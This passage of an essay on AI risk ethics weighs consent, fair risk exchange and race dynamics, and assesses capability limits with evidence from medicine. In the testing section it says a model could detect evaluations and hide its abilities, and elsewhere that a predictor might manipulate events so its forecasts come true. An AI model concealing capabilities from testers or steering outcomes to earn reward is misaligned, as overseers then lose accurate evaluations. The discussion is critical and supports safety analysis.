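Waiting for near-perfect safety can lead to more deaths when the existing alternative is dangerous. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for the American research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

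A car that is 10% safer than a human driver still kills people, and some of them might have lived if a human had been driving. But total deaths fall from the start as long as the cars replace human drivers and people don't travel much more because of them. Engineers can also learn from each crash and improve the whole fleet, whereas in Bostrom's models, safety improves only before the launch, and a failed launch leaves nobody to learn from it. Kalra and Groves could also start from the road deaths that governments count every year, while nobody has a comparable record for estimating the risk of extinction.

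Their result supports releasing the laboratory's limited system before it is perfect, since its risk is already negligible. The maximal system would be more like a fleet of cars that are safer on an ordinary day but share a fault that could make them all crash at once. To decide whether to allow those cars, a regulator would need to know how likely the fault is and whether anyone could stop them in time, not just how many lives they save on ordinary days.

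## May developers impose that risk on people who have not agreed to it?

The patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison risks only his own life and can refuse the operation. But if the laboratory releases the most capable system it knows how to build, it puts 100 million people at risk without asking them. Similarly, a fault shared by a whole fleet of cars would endanger pedestrians who never ride in one.

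*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses a taxi ride to illustrate the problem. You are in the back seat with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, who at least asks his passengers, Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk.

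The benefits of an AI model are also far larger than saving five minutes, so the larger stakes alone don't show that Altman's choice is worse, although Häggström thinks they do. But suppose the driver is carrying a kidney that will save a patient only if it arrives on time. With four people in the car, the jump would cause 0.04 expected deaths and save one life, and most people would still want the driver to ask the passengers first.

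### Expected benefit

Standard risk analysis permits a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, each multiplied by its probability. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) explains that this works well when there are enough cases for chance to even out. For example, if a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, making them compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 people a year.

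Chance doesn't even out in a single decision. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people means fewer expected deaths than a one-in-ten chance of killing one person, but nobody can know which choice will kill fewer. Governments can deal with this by applying the same rule to many decisions, so that the outcomes even out. Hansson points out that no number of decisions is large enough to even out a nuclear war, and the same is true of human extinction.

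Comparing totals also ignores who gains and who loses. Hansson's example is a polluting Swedish factory whose profits benefit the whole country while its neighbours breathe the fumes. The laboratory could be in a similar position. At a p of one in 25,000, the maximal system causes 4,000 expected deaths and saves 5,000 more people in a year than the limited system, so it passes the test. If those 5,000 all belong to the 100 million people at risk, each person at risk has a one in 20,000 chance of being saved, which is slightly higher than their chance of dying in the catastrophe. If the 5,000 are instead scattered among eight billion people, the totals are the same, but the chance of being saved falls to one in 1.6 million, and each person at risk is 64 times as likely to die because of the system as to be saved by it.

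### Consent

Hansson starts instead from a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk. This right holds unless something overrides it, but it is hard to say what does. Driving through a town slightly raises the residents' risk of death, so an absolute right would forbid it. A threshold below which risks don't count would solve this, but the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that traditional theories of rights offer no principled way to set one, since under them even stealing a penny violates someone's rights. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights has not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

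Requiring everyone's permission doesn't work, because anyone could then veto another person's driving or coal fire. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions, but even reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, and nobody has shown that they would agree on one rule.

Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would halt technological progress. He asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This standard is more realistic, but it still leaves the outvoted minority at risk, and people in India have no vote in an American election. A parliament that licenses a nuclear power station also overrules some of the neighbours. Those neighbours can later vote the government out and have the plant closed, but nobody could correct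 a decision that had led to extinction.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal is to consider the whole pattern of risks in a society, which avoids giving each person a veto. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey, but she benefits from living where everyone, including her, may drive. People also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, one person may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while using goods from a distant factory that endangers someone else.

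On this approach, people may impose a risk on someone if the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Hansson's final rule also requires the system to be equitable. Otherwise, a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only marginally better off than they would be outside society.

This is the most convincing of the three accounts. It explains why a driver doesn't need every pedestrian's permission, and it requires a developer to justify exposing each person to the risk, which is harder than showing that the total benefits outweigh the total harms.

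However, Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and he doesn't say exactly what makes a system equitable or what it has to be better than. Almost any arrangement is better than life outside society, but the laboratory has much more to prove if the comparison is with the limited system. The exchange is also rather one-sided with AI. A pedestrian can learn to drive, but very few people could train a frontier model and impose a similar risk in return. Most people would have to receive their share of the benefits as cures or higher incomes, so the fairness of the exchange depends on who gets those.

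Small risks add up, which is another reason to look at the whole system. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not halt AI development if it had less than a 2% chance of causing extinction. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter" and argues that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving 35 releases.

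### Jonas and the stake nobody may offer

Hans Jonas thought that some risks are too great to take for any benefit. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that technology had extended human power well beyond people's ability to foresee its effects. He held that when forecasts conflict, people should give priority to the bad ones. Technology, he argued, takes large steps that may be impossible to reverse, unlike evolution, whose steps are small enough that mistakes are tolerable.

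Jonas allowed people to gamble with their own lives and sometimes with other people's interests. He thought a statesman might stake a nation's whole future to save it from destruction, though never merely to make it better off. But he held that nobody may stake humanity's existence. He reasoned that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. On this view, the prospect of 1,400-year lives can't justify even a small chance of extinction. Universal consent wouldn't help, because Jonas denied that humanity has a right to commit suicide, which also rules out Shiller's proposal for a voluntary and comfortable end.

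Taken literally, Jonas's rule forbids everything. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Staying at home has some chance of starting one too. The rule therefore needs a threshold for how plausible a catastrophe must be before it counts, but Jonas didn't give a figure for one.

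A more serious objection is Aaronson's argument that not building AI may also endanger humanity. In one forecast, an engineered disease kills everyone because nobody built the AI system that could have stopped it. If every option puts humanity at risk, a rule against ever taking that risk can't guide the choice.

The natural fix is to choose whichever option makes extinction least likely. This keeps much of what Jonas wanted, because wealth and longer lives still can't justify a higher risk of extinction. It also makes haste hard to justify. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year and superintelligence would remove them all. It would still take more than two centuries of avoided danger to offset a 20% risk of extinction from launching it, and safety researchers could use some of that time to make the launch safer.

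Even the repaired rule doesn't cover the laboratory's catastrophe, which would kill 100 million people but leave billions alive. Assessing that risk requires returning to fairness and consent.

### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists have faced such a decision before. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that might make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer travelled to discuss this with the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled concluding that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.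 The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The three men deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy. Even so, they found that the air always lost energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion produced it. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the margin was this narrow only at billions of degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and Trinity released about 100 million times too little energy to do so. The report nevertheless concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex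 and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The people running the project made the decision themselves, and the public couldn't object to a bomb it didn't know about. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton reportedly said the project would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. The LessWrong post gives reasons to doubt Compton's account. If it is accurate, a few scientists had decided to accept up to about 7,000 expected deaths among some 2.3 billion people.

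Häggström quotes the report's final sentence and writes that the test went ahead despite the remaining doubt. But the report dates from a year after Trinity, so it can't show what the physicists believed beforehand. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they already knew that ignition was impossible. That seems slightly too strong, since Wiescher and Langanke say nobody could rule out ignition without data on the reactions. Physicists at Oak Ridge obtained those data in the 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. The scientists of 1945 probably had a very good argument, but they hadn't tested one of its main assumptions.

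The survival of the atmosphere doesn't prove that they decided well. Hansson imagines an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. She acts wrongly even if the bridge holds. For the same reason, releasing GPT-5 was not necessarily an acceptable risk just because it caused no catastrophe.

### Are AI safety tests comparable?

Häggström finds similar doubt in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research. Häggström argues that the tests developers run before release can't justify confidence, because users will put a model in far more situations than the tests can cover. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide its abilities, and testers have to work with the model before anyone knows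 whether that is safe.

The physicists calculated whether a catastrophe could happen, while OpenAI assessed one ability that a catastrophe might require. A model that could copy itself would still need some reason to cause harm and a way to defeat the people trying to stop it. Developers also release models in a series and can learn from the weaker ones, although Häggström notes that people keep discovering new abilities in a model for months after its release.

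The most important difference is that AI developers have no equation comparable to the physicists', which makes their position look worse. The physicists could assume the worst about each doubtful quantity and still find that the air wouldn't burn. When a model passes a test, AI developers learn only that the testers didn't find a danger. To be 95% confident from experience alone that p was below one in 20,000, the laboratory would need about 60,000 independent releases without a catastrophe.

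A failed test is still a good reason to stop a release, so Häggström overstates the case when he calls the whole testing procedure "strictly speaking, useless" if models can deceive their testers. But a passed test that is enough for an ordinary product may be far too little for a system that could kill millions. Hansson observes that someone who has checked a revolver and found it empty can reasonably say they know it is unloaded, and still reasonably refuse to let anyone point it at their head and pull the trigger.

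### What the public says

Developers might argue that the public wants superintelligence and has in effect agreed to the risk. Three American surveys included questions about AI that outperforms people: Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

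| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Do you support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe (30% never); 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |
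| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: smarter-than-human AI should stay unbuilt until its makers can show that they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

The 82% is the least informative of these figures, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they hear no argument against it. The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between policies. Mandatory safety standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, even though the ban would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. Most voters seem to want somebody to control the risk, and to care less about how.

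The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, and Bryson Gillette ran the survey for the institute. But respondents read about benefits as well as risks, and 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. At least a fifth must therefore have thought so and still wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build it. When asked who should decide, respondents ranked technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies.

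More recent polls have found similar views. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A few days before the November 2026 elections, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

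These polls surveyed only Americans, many of whom have probably thought little about superintelligence. The results are a weak basis for a permanent ban, but they make it very hard for a developer to claim that the public has tacitly consented.

### What a developer would have to show

A developer who claims a right to release the maximal system needs an estimate of p that outsiders can check, with doubtful assumptions resolved against the system, as in the 1946 report. The estimate should cover the later releases that the same policy would permit, including those by rival companies. Even if the total benefits exceed the total harms, the people at risk should be better off than they would be with the limited system and receive a fair share of the gains. A public body that answers to them and can refuse the release should also have approved it. If the system could end humanity, the developer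 must also show that releasing it makes extinction less likely than waiting would.

All this would show only that developers have a right to impose the risk. A town that licenses a factory doesn't oblige anyone to build it. A duty to release the maximal system would need a further argument, such as that patients whom nothing else could save have a strong claim to help. But a developer who has no right to impose the risk can't have a duty to impose it, however many patients need the system.

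## What can a developer hold back, and what is lost by it?

A developer who has no right to release the maximal system may still build something less capable. This is an easy choice for the laboratory, because the limited system keeps five-sixths of the benefit and almost none of the danger. Real limits may offer a much worse trade-off, depending on what the developer leaves out and whether somebody else can put it back.

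### Less computation

The crudest limit is on size. In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed indefinite hard limits on how much computation goes into training any one neural network and how fast the finished network may run. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, learn from examples and have reliably improved as developers used more computation to train them. By Aguirre's estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. Running such a model at the speed people process text takes between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second.

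The limit on training is meant to stop developers from creating something they can neither predict nor control. A speed limit makes sense because a network working thousands of times faster than its supervisors could do a lot of damage before they noticed. Both have the practical advantage that an inspector can check them by counting operations, without judging how intelligent a system is.

But computation is only a rough guide to capability. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and a developer who starts from an existing model needs far fewer operations. Engineers can also write software that lets a model search the web or call itself repeatedly, which adds abilities without more training. If engineers halve the computation an ability requires, a fixed limit lets them build what used to take twice that limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to stop capability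 from rising.

Aguirre's forecasts suggest a larger gap. He listed fifteen human abilities that the systems of 2024 mostly lacked, and estimated how AI would come to match people in each. For agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals, he gave a 5% chance that larger versions of existing systems would be enough and a 90% chance that developers would have to add other known techniques. For careful multistep reasoning, the figures were 10% and 85%. If he was right, a limit on scale would do fairly little to prevent agency, though it would make the resulting agents weaker.

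It also takes away usefulness indiscriminately. A smaller model is worse at designing weapons, but it is probably worse at diagnosing cancer too.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's later essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes a more selective rule. Developers could build systems that are strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not in all three. Aguirre thinks systems strong in only one cause the fewest problems. Examples are an automatic auction bidder (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go (intelligence). Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but need much more care. He calls everything short of the full combination "Tool AI", and compares it to a chainsaw, which is not safe merely because it is a tool.

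The rule addresses loss of control. A brilliant general system that only answers questions leaves people to carry out its suggestions, and an autonomous system that only plays Go cannot interfere with a power station. If a tool does act by itself, Aguirre wants its makers to guarantee limits on what it can do by stating the probability of failure and giving a reason to believe that number, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always switch the system off. Such proofs exist for short programs, and he hopes AI will help extend them to long ones.

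Aguirre thinks people would give up "surprisingly little", because biologists and chemists with powerful tools could make most of the discoveries that an artificial scientist would. He admits that cures would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He also argues that waiting is much safer than rushing, since nearly everyone would still enjoy the benefits in the end. That is plausible for a short wait, but at the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, more than 1.2 billion people would die during a twenty-year wait.

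Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". Criminals could use them to design chemical weapons or impersonate people, and anyone who can download and modify a model can usually remove its safety measures. Employers could replace many workers even without the forbidden combination of autonomy, generality and capability. The software that makes a general, capable model autonomous can also be quite simple, so a developer who follows the rule may still be selling most of what someone else needs to break it.

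A more awkward problem is that AI systems have advanced since Aguirre wrote *Close the Gates*. He considered tools manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the time, and he cited a study in which AI matched skilled people on well-defined computer tasks of up to about 30 minutes. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, describes it running loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinating more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, against 17.9% for the previous version.

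Such a system seems to have all three properties to a considerable degree, so applying Aguirre's rule strictly might mean withdrawing products that people already rely on. The freelance scores also give some idea of what would be lost. They don't separate autonomy from general skill, but a model that only answered questions would leave its user to do most of each project.

### Prediction without goals

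A developer can also build a system to explain the world without trying to change it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. If several theories fitted the evidence, the answer would take them all into account instead of relying confidently on one.

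A system built without goals can still acquire them during training. If it is rewarded whenever its forecasts come true, it might predict that a bank will fail, cause depositors to panic, and so make the forecast correct. After enough training, it could learn to choose forecasts for their effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers. People could also restrict the system to hypothetical questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast.

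The system's proposed uses are helping scientists, supporting research on building superintelligence safely, and guarding against harmful actions by other AI systems. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

Scientist AI is designed not to act, so it could suggest a promising malaria drug, but someone else would have to make and test it. That loss may be tolerable in medicine, where people run the trials anyway, but much bigger in jobs like rewriting a company's software, where most of the value lies in doing the work. Developers could recover some of this value by having an AI agent do the work with Scientist AI as a guard. But the agent would bring its own dangers, and safety would depend on the guard detecting them.

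A determined user could also defeat the design by asking what a skilled agent would do next, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. A short program that repeats those steps turns a system with no goals into an agent. Honest predictions are useful to people with bad intentions too, since a system that can explain how a disease spreads can help someone spread it. So Scientist AI addresses the danger of a system pursuing its own ends, but a developer still has to control who uses it and for what.

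### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A developer who worries mainly about misuse can try to keep dangerous facts out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge that might help someone make biological weapons. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Most developers leave such facts in the training data and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the model's files can often undo that teaching easily.

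O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the training text. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a second program to select which of those to remove. This added less than 1% to the computation for training. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on filtered and unfiltered text. To attack the filtered models, they trained them further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats.

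The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no decline on standard tests of unrelated abilities. This is about the best trade-off between safety and usefulness that anyone has measured for a limit of this kind. But those tests don't measure the loss of the filtered knowledge itself, which affects everyone, including a virologist who needs it to develop a vaccine.

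The researchers found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine might look up what it had never learned. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to much larger models, which may be able to work out missing facts from related ones.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Information about growing a dangerous virus appears in fairly few documents. It is much harder to see what a developer could remove to produce a model that programs very well but can't break into computers, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. And removing information about viruses doesn't prevent a model from behaving badly in other ways.

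### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Large companies sometimes promise restraint in more general terms. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which calls for systems that exceed human ability but remain under human control and work for people's benefit. They would tend to specialise in particular problems, and their autonomy would be limited. His examples were medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. He also wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how to contain an AI that keeps getting smarter.

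This is close to Aguirre's rule, since Microsoft would seek extreme intelligence and give up some generality and autonomy. Suleyman's candour about containment makes the statement more serious than most corporate announcements. But it commits Microsoft to very little, since it sets no limit on training or autonomy and names nobody outside the company who could say that a project had gone too far. A companion for everyone is also a strange example of a specialised system, since people would presumably want to talk to it about anything.

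### Building the system and restricting access

Companies often build the more capable system and then control who can use it. Because this limits release rather than capability, it mainly protects against misuse. It does nothing about accidents during development and relatively little about a system that is itself inclined to do harm.

OpenAI made delayed release famous with GPT-2, a program that continued any passage of text it was given. In February 2019 the company announced a version with 1.5 billion parameters but released only the smallest, with 124 million, because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

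When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of generated news articles, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 of the version released in August. Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had also trained and published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

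OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was sensible. The model turned out to be too weak to do much damage, but nobody could have been sure of that in February 2019, and releasing smaller versions first gave OpenAI a way to check. The only loss was that outside researchers had to wait for a text generator. The same delay would do far more harm if the system saved thousands of lives a year.

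In 2026, Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too disruptive for existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, the two models are "the same underlying model". Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

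When the safeguards flag a question to Fable, a less capable model usually answers it. In most applications, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Anthropic says it does this because people could misuse the full model to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

For most purposes the loss seems small. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The restrictions affect people who work in the guarded fields without approval much more. Anthropic has had to revise the biology safeguards on Fable 5 because they flagged too many harmless questions. By default it also keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which some users will reasonably dislike.

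Unlike filtering, restricted access lets an approved vaccine laboratory use the full model. But the dangerous ability still exists, and a thief who copied the model would have all of it, as would a dishonest employee of an approved organisation. Users may also find ways to disguise a question so that the safeguards miss it. In the laboratory's choice, access controls could lower p substantially if the catastrophe would come from misuse, but probably not by much if it would come from the system's own conduct.

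### Which benefits need the most capable systems?

Aguirre's claim that people would lose surprisingly little is hard to assess in general, but it can be compared with two recent results in medicine, one from a specialised system and the other from general ones.

In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the final results of a Swedish breast screening trial in *The Lancet*. About half of the women had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the others, software that only reads mammograms gave each set of images a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest score.

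Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the other study, which appeared in *Science* on 22 October. The study's system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, works through simulated cases by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores.

| | Breast screening trial | Microsoft's study |
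|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 106,000 women, assigned to a group at random | 304 difficult published cases and a separate set of more typical emergency cases, all simulated |
| With AI | Screening found 80.5% of cancers | 83% correct on difficult cases, 80% on emergency cases |
| Without AI | Screening found 73.8% of cancers | Physicians were correct on 36% of difficult cases with reference materials and 22% without; 47% on emergency cases |
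| Other results | No more false alarms; 12% fewer cancers between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance | A cheaper version was correct on 81% of difficult cases |

Interim results from the Swedish trial had also shown that the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Microsoft's orchestrator is a set of instructions for general language models made by other companies, not the specialised medical machine that the project's name suggests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version. A single model plays five doctors, who debate each step. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the favourite, and a third objects to wasteful tests. In the 2026 study, Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026)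 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

In the 2025 figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the difficult cases without the orchestrator, and its later model o3 solved 78.6%, a gain of 29 points. Adding the orchestrator to o3 raised the score only to 81.9%, though it cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more from the orchestrator, and the average improvement was 11 points. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that in the newer study the orchestrator's gains were limited in emergency cases.

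So this benefit seems to need a capable general model, because a difficult case can involve almost any part of medicine, and sometimes things outside it. In one of the 2025 cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With the orchestrator, its questions covered hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

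It is much less certain whether the benefit needs the *most* capable model. In its most accurate setting, the 2025 version with o3 solved 85.5% of the cases, slightly more than the 83% in the newer study. These results give no reason to think that each new model is needed for these cases, though they don't show that progress has stopped, because the two studies may have used different settings. By November 2026, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

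Restricting AI to narrow tasks would rule out this system. Restricting autonomy would make it only slightly less useful, because a doctor can ask the questions and order the tests. A training limit that allowed models as good as o3 would not harm it. Filtering might affect its performance on some infectious diseases, but nobody has tested that.

The two studies measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly. The Swedish researchers studied real patients but did not show that fewer women died. Microsoft's study left out the specialist teams who would normally handle the hardest cases, and its results don't show whether anyone would receive better treatment. Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the patients in the difficult cases was healthy, so they couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Microsoft plans a study with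 real patients at a Boston hospital.

Both cases also concern diagnosis. They are fairly good evidence that useful medical AI doesn't have to be maximal, but almost no evidence on whether a less capable system could find a treatment for ageing, and the prospect of such a treatment gives Bostrom's argument most of its force. Someone who believes that only the maximal system could find one may be right.

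A developer can get better evidence about its own systems by running the limited and maximal versions on the same cases, as Nori and colleagues did with different models. The laboratory would learn whether the additional 5,000 lives a year depend on the extra capability, or whether a simpler change to the limited system, such as better questions, would save most of them. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell whether it is imposing a pointless limit, which the conditional duty forbids.

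## Does holding back achieve anything if others go ahead?

A limit on capability may also achieve nothing if a rival ignores it. Suppose the laboratory stops at the limited system, and six months later another company releases one as capable and dangerous as the system the laboratory declined to build. The laboratory has lost customers, and 100 million people are at risk anyway. People who work on dangerous technologies have often concluded from this reasoning that they may as well do the work themselves.

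### "If I don't, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In his example, a scientist is offered a job improving chemical and biological weapons. She thinks it would be better if her country did no such research, but she correctly points out that somebody else will take the job if she doesn't. Glover noted that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since someone else would always take that job too.

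He thought consequences decide such cases, so he couldn't simply call the work forbidden. His main reply was that refusing has consequences too. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research can look for more useful work that the other applicants might not have done. Her refusal also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among her colleagues, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she took the job and worked as slowly as she could, she would have to lie constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of her life.

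Glover admitted that these side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. But few people who can build frontier AI systems are in that position. They can easily find other work, and people notice when they leave.

Some side effects also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover called these spirals. A company that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same, so its decision may change much more than its own release date.

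Small contributions count as well. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits feel moral qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Because nobody would miss one bean, each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even a share too small to notice. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his paper for students, describes a related mistake, the "size illusion", which is to conclude that because one donor can't end a famine, the donor can't make a significant difference to anyone. An engineer who says that nobody can stop the AI race may be making the same mistake if a month's delay would give safety researchers time to find a serious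 fault.

### Wrong together

Sometimes, though, one person's choice makes no difference. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) discusses one of his examples, in which two people shoot Parfit at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

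Parfit later withdrew part of this argument. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he still held that the two killers act wrongly together, because together they could have spared their victim. But if we judge each act only by what it changes, neither acts wrongly alone. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each made the other more likely to do so, and each did wrong by agreeing.

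Two companies may each release a dangerous system because the other is going to. Even if they never made an agreement, each gives the other a reason to keep racing whenever it announces that the race is unstoppable.

Parfit also distinguished two ways people can be stuck with a bad outcome. In a "flat valley", someone who aims for a better outcome alone changes nothing. Trying does no harm, so anyone who sees even a slight chance that enough others will join ought to try. On a "lower peak", someone who tries alone makes things worse.

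If the outcome will be the same whoever builds the system, the excuse that someone else will build it isn't a reason to build. A company needs the stronger claim that the system would do more harm if a rival built it, usually because the rival is less careful.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and its probability is one in 2,000 with the laboratory's maximal system and one in 1,000 with the rival's. If finishing first prevents the other from releasing its system, the laboratory can reduce expected deaths from 100,000 to 50,000 by winning. But if both systems are released, the laboratory adds about 50,000 expected deaths to the rival's 100,000. Competing products usually all reach the market, so a company that justifies going ahead by saying it is more careful has to explain how it would stop the less careful company from releasing its system.

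### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

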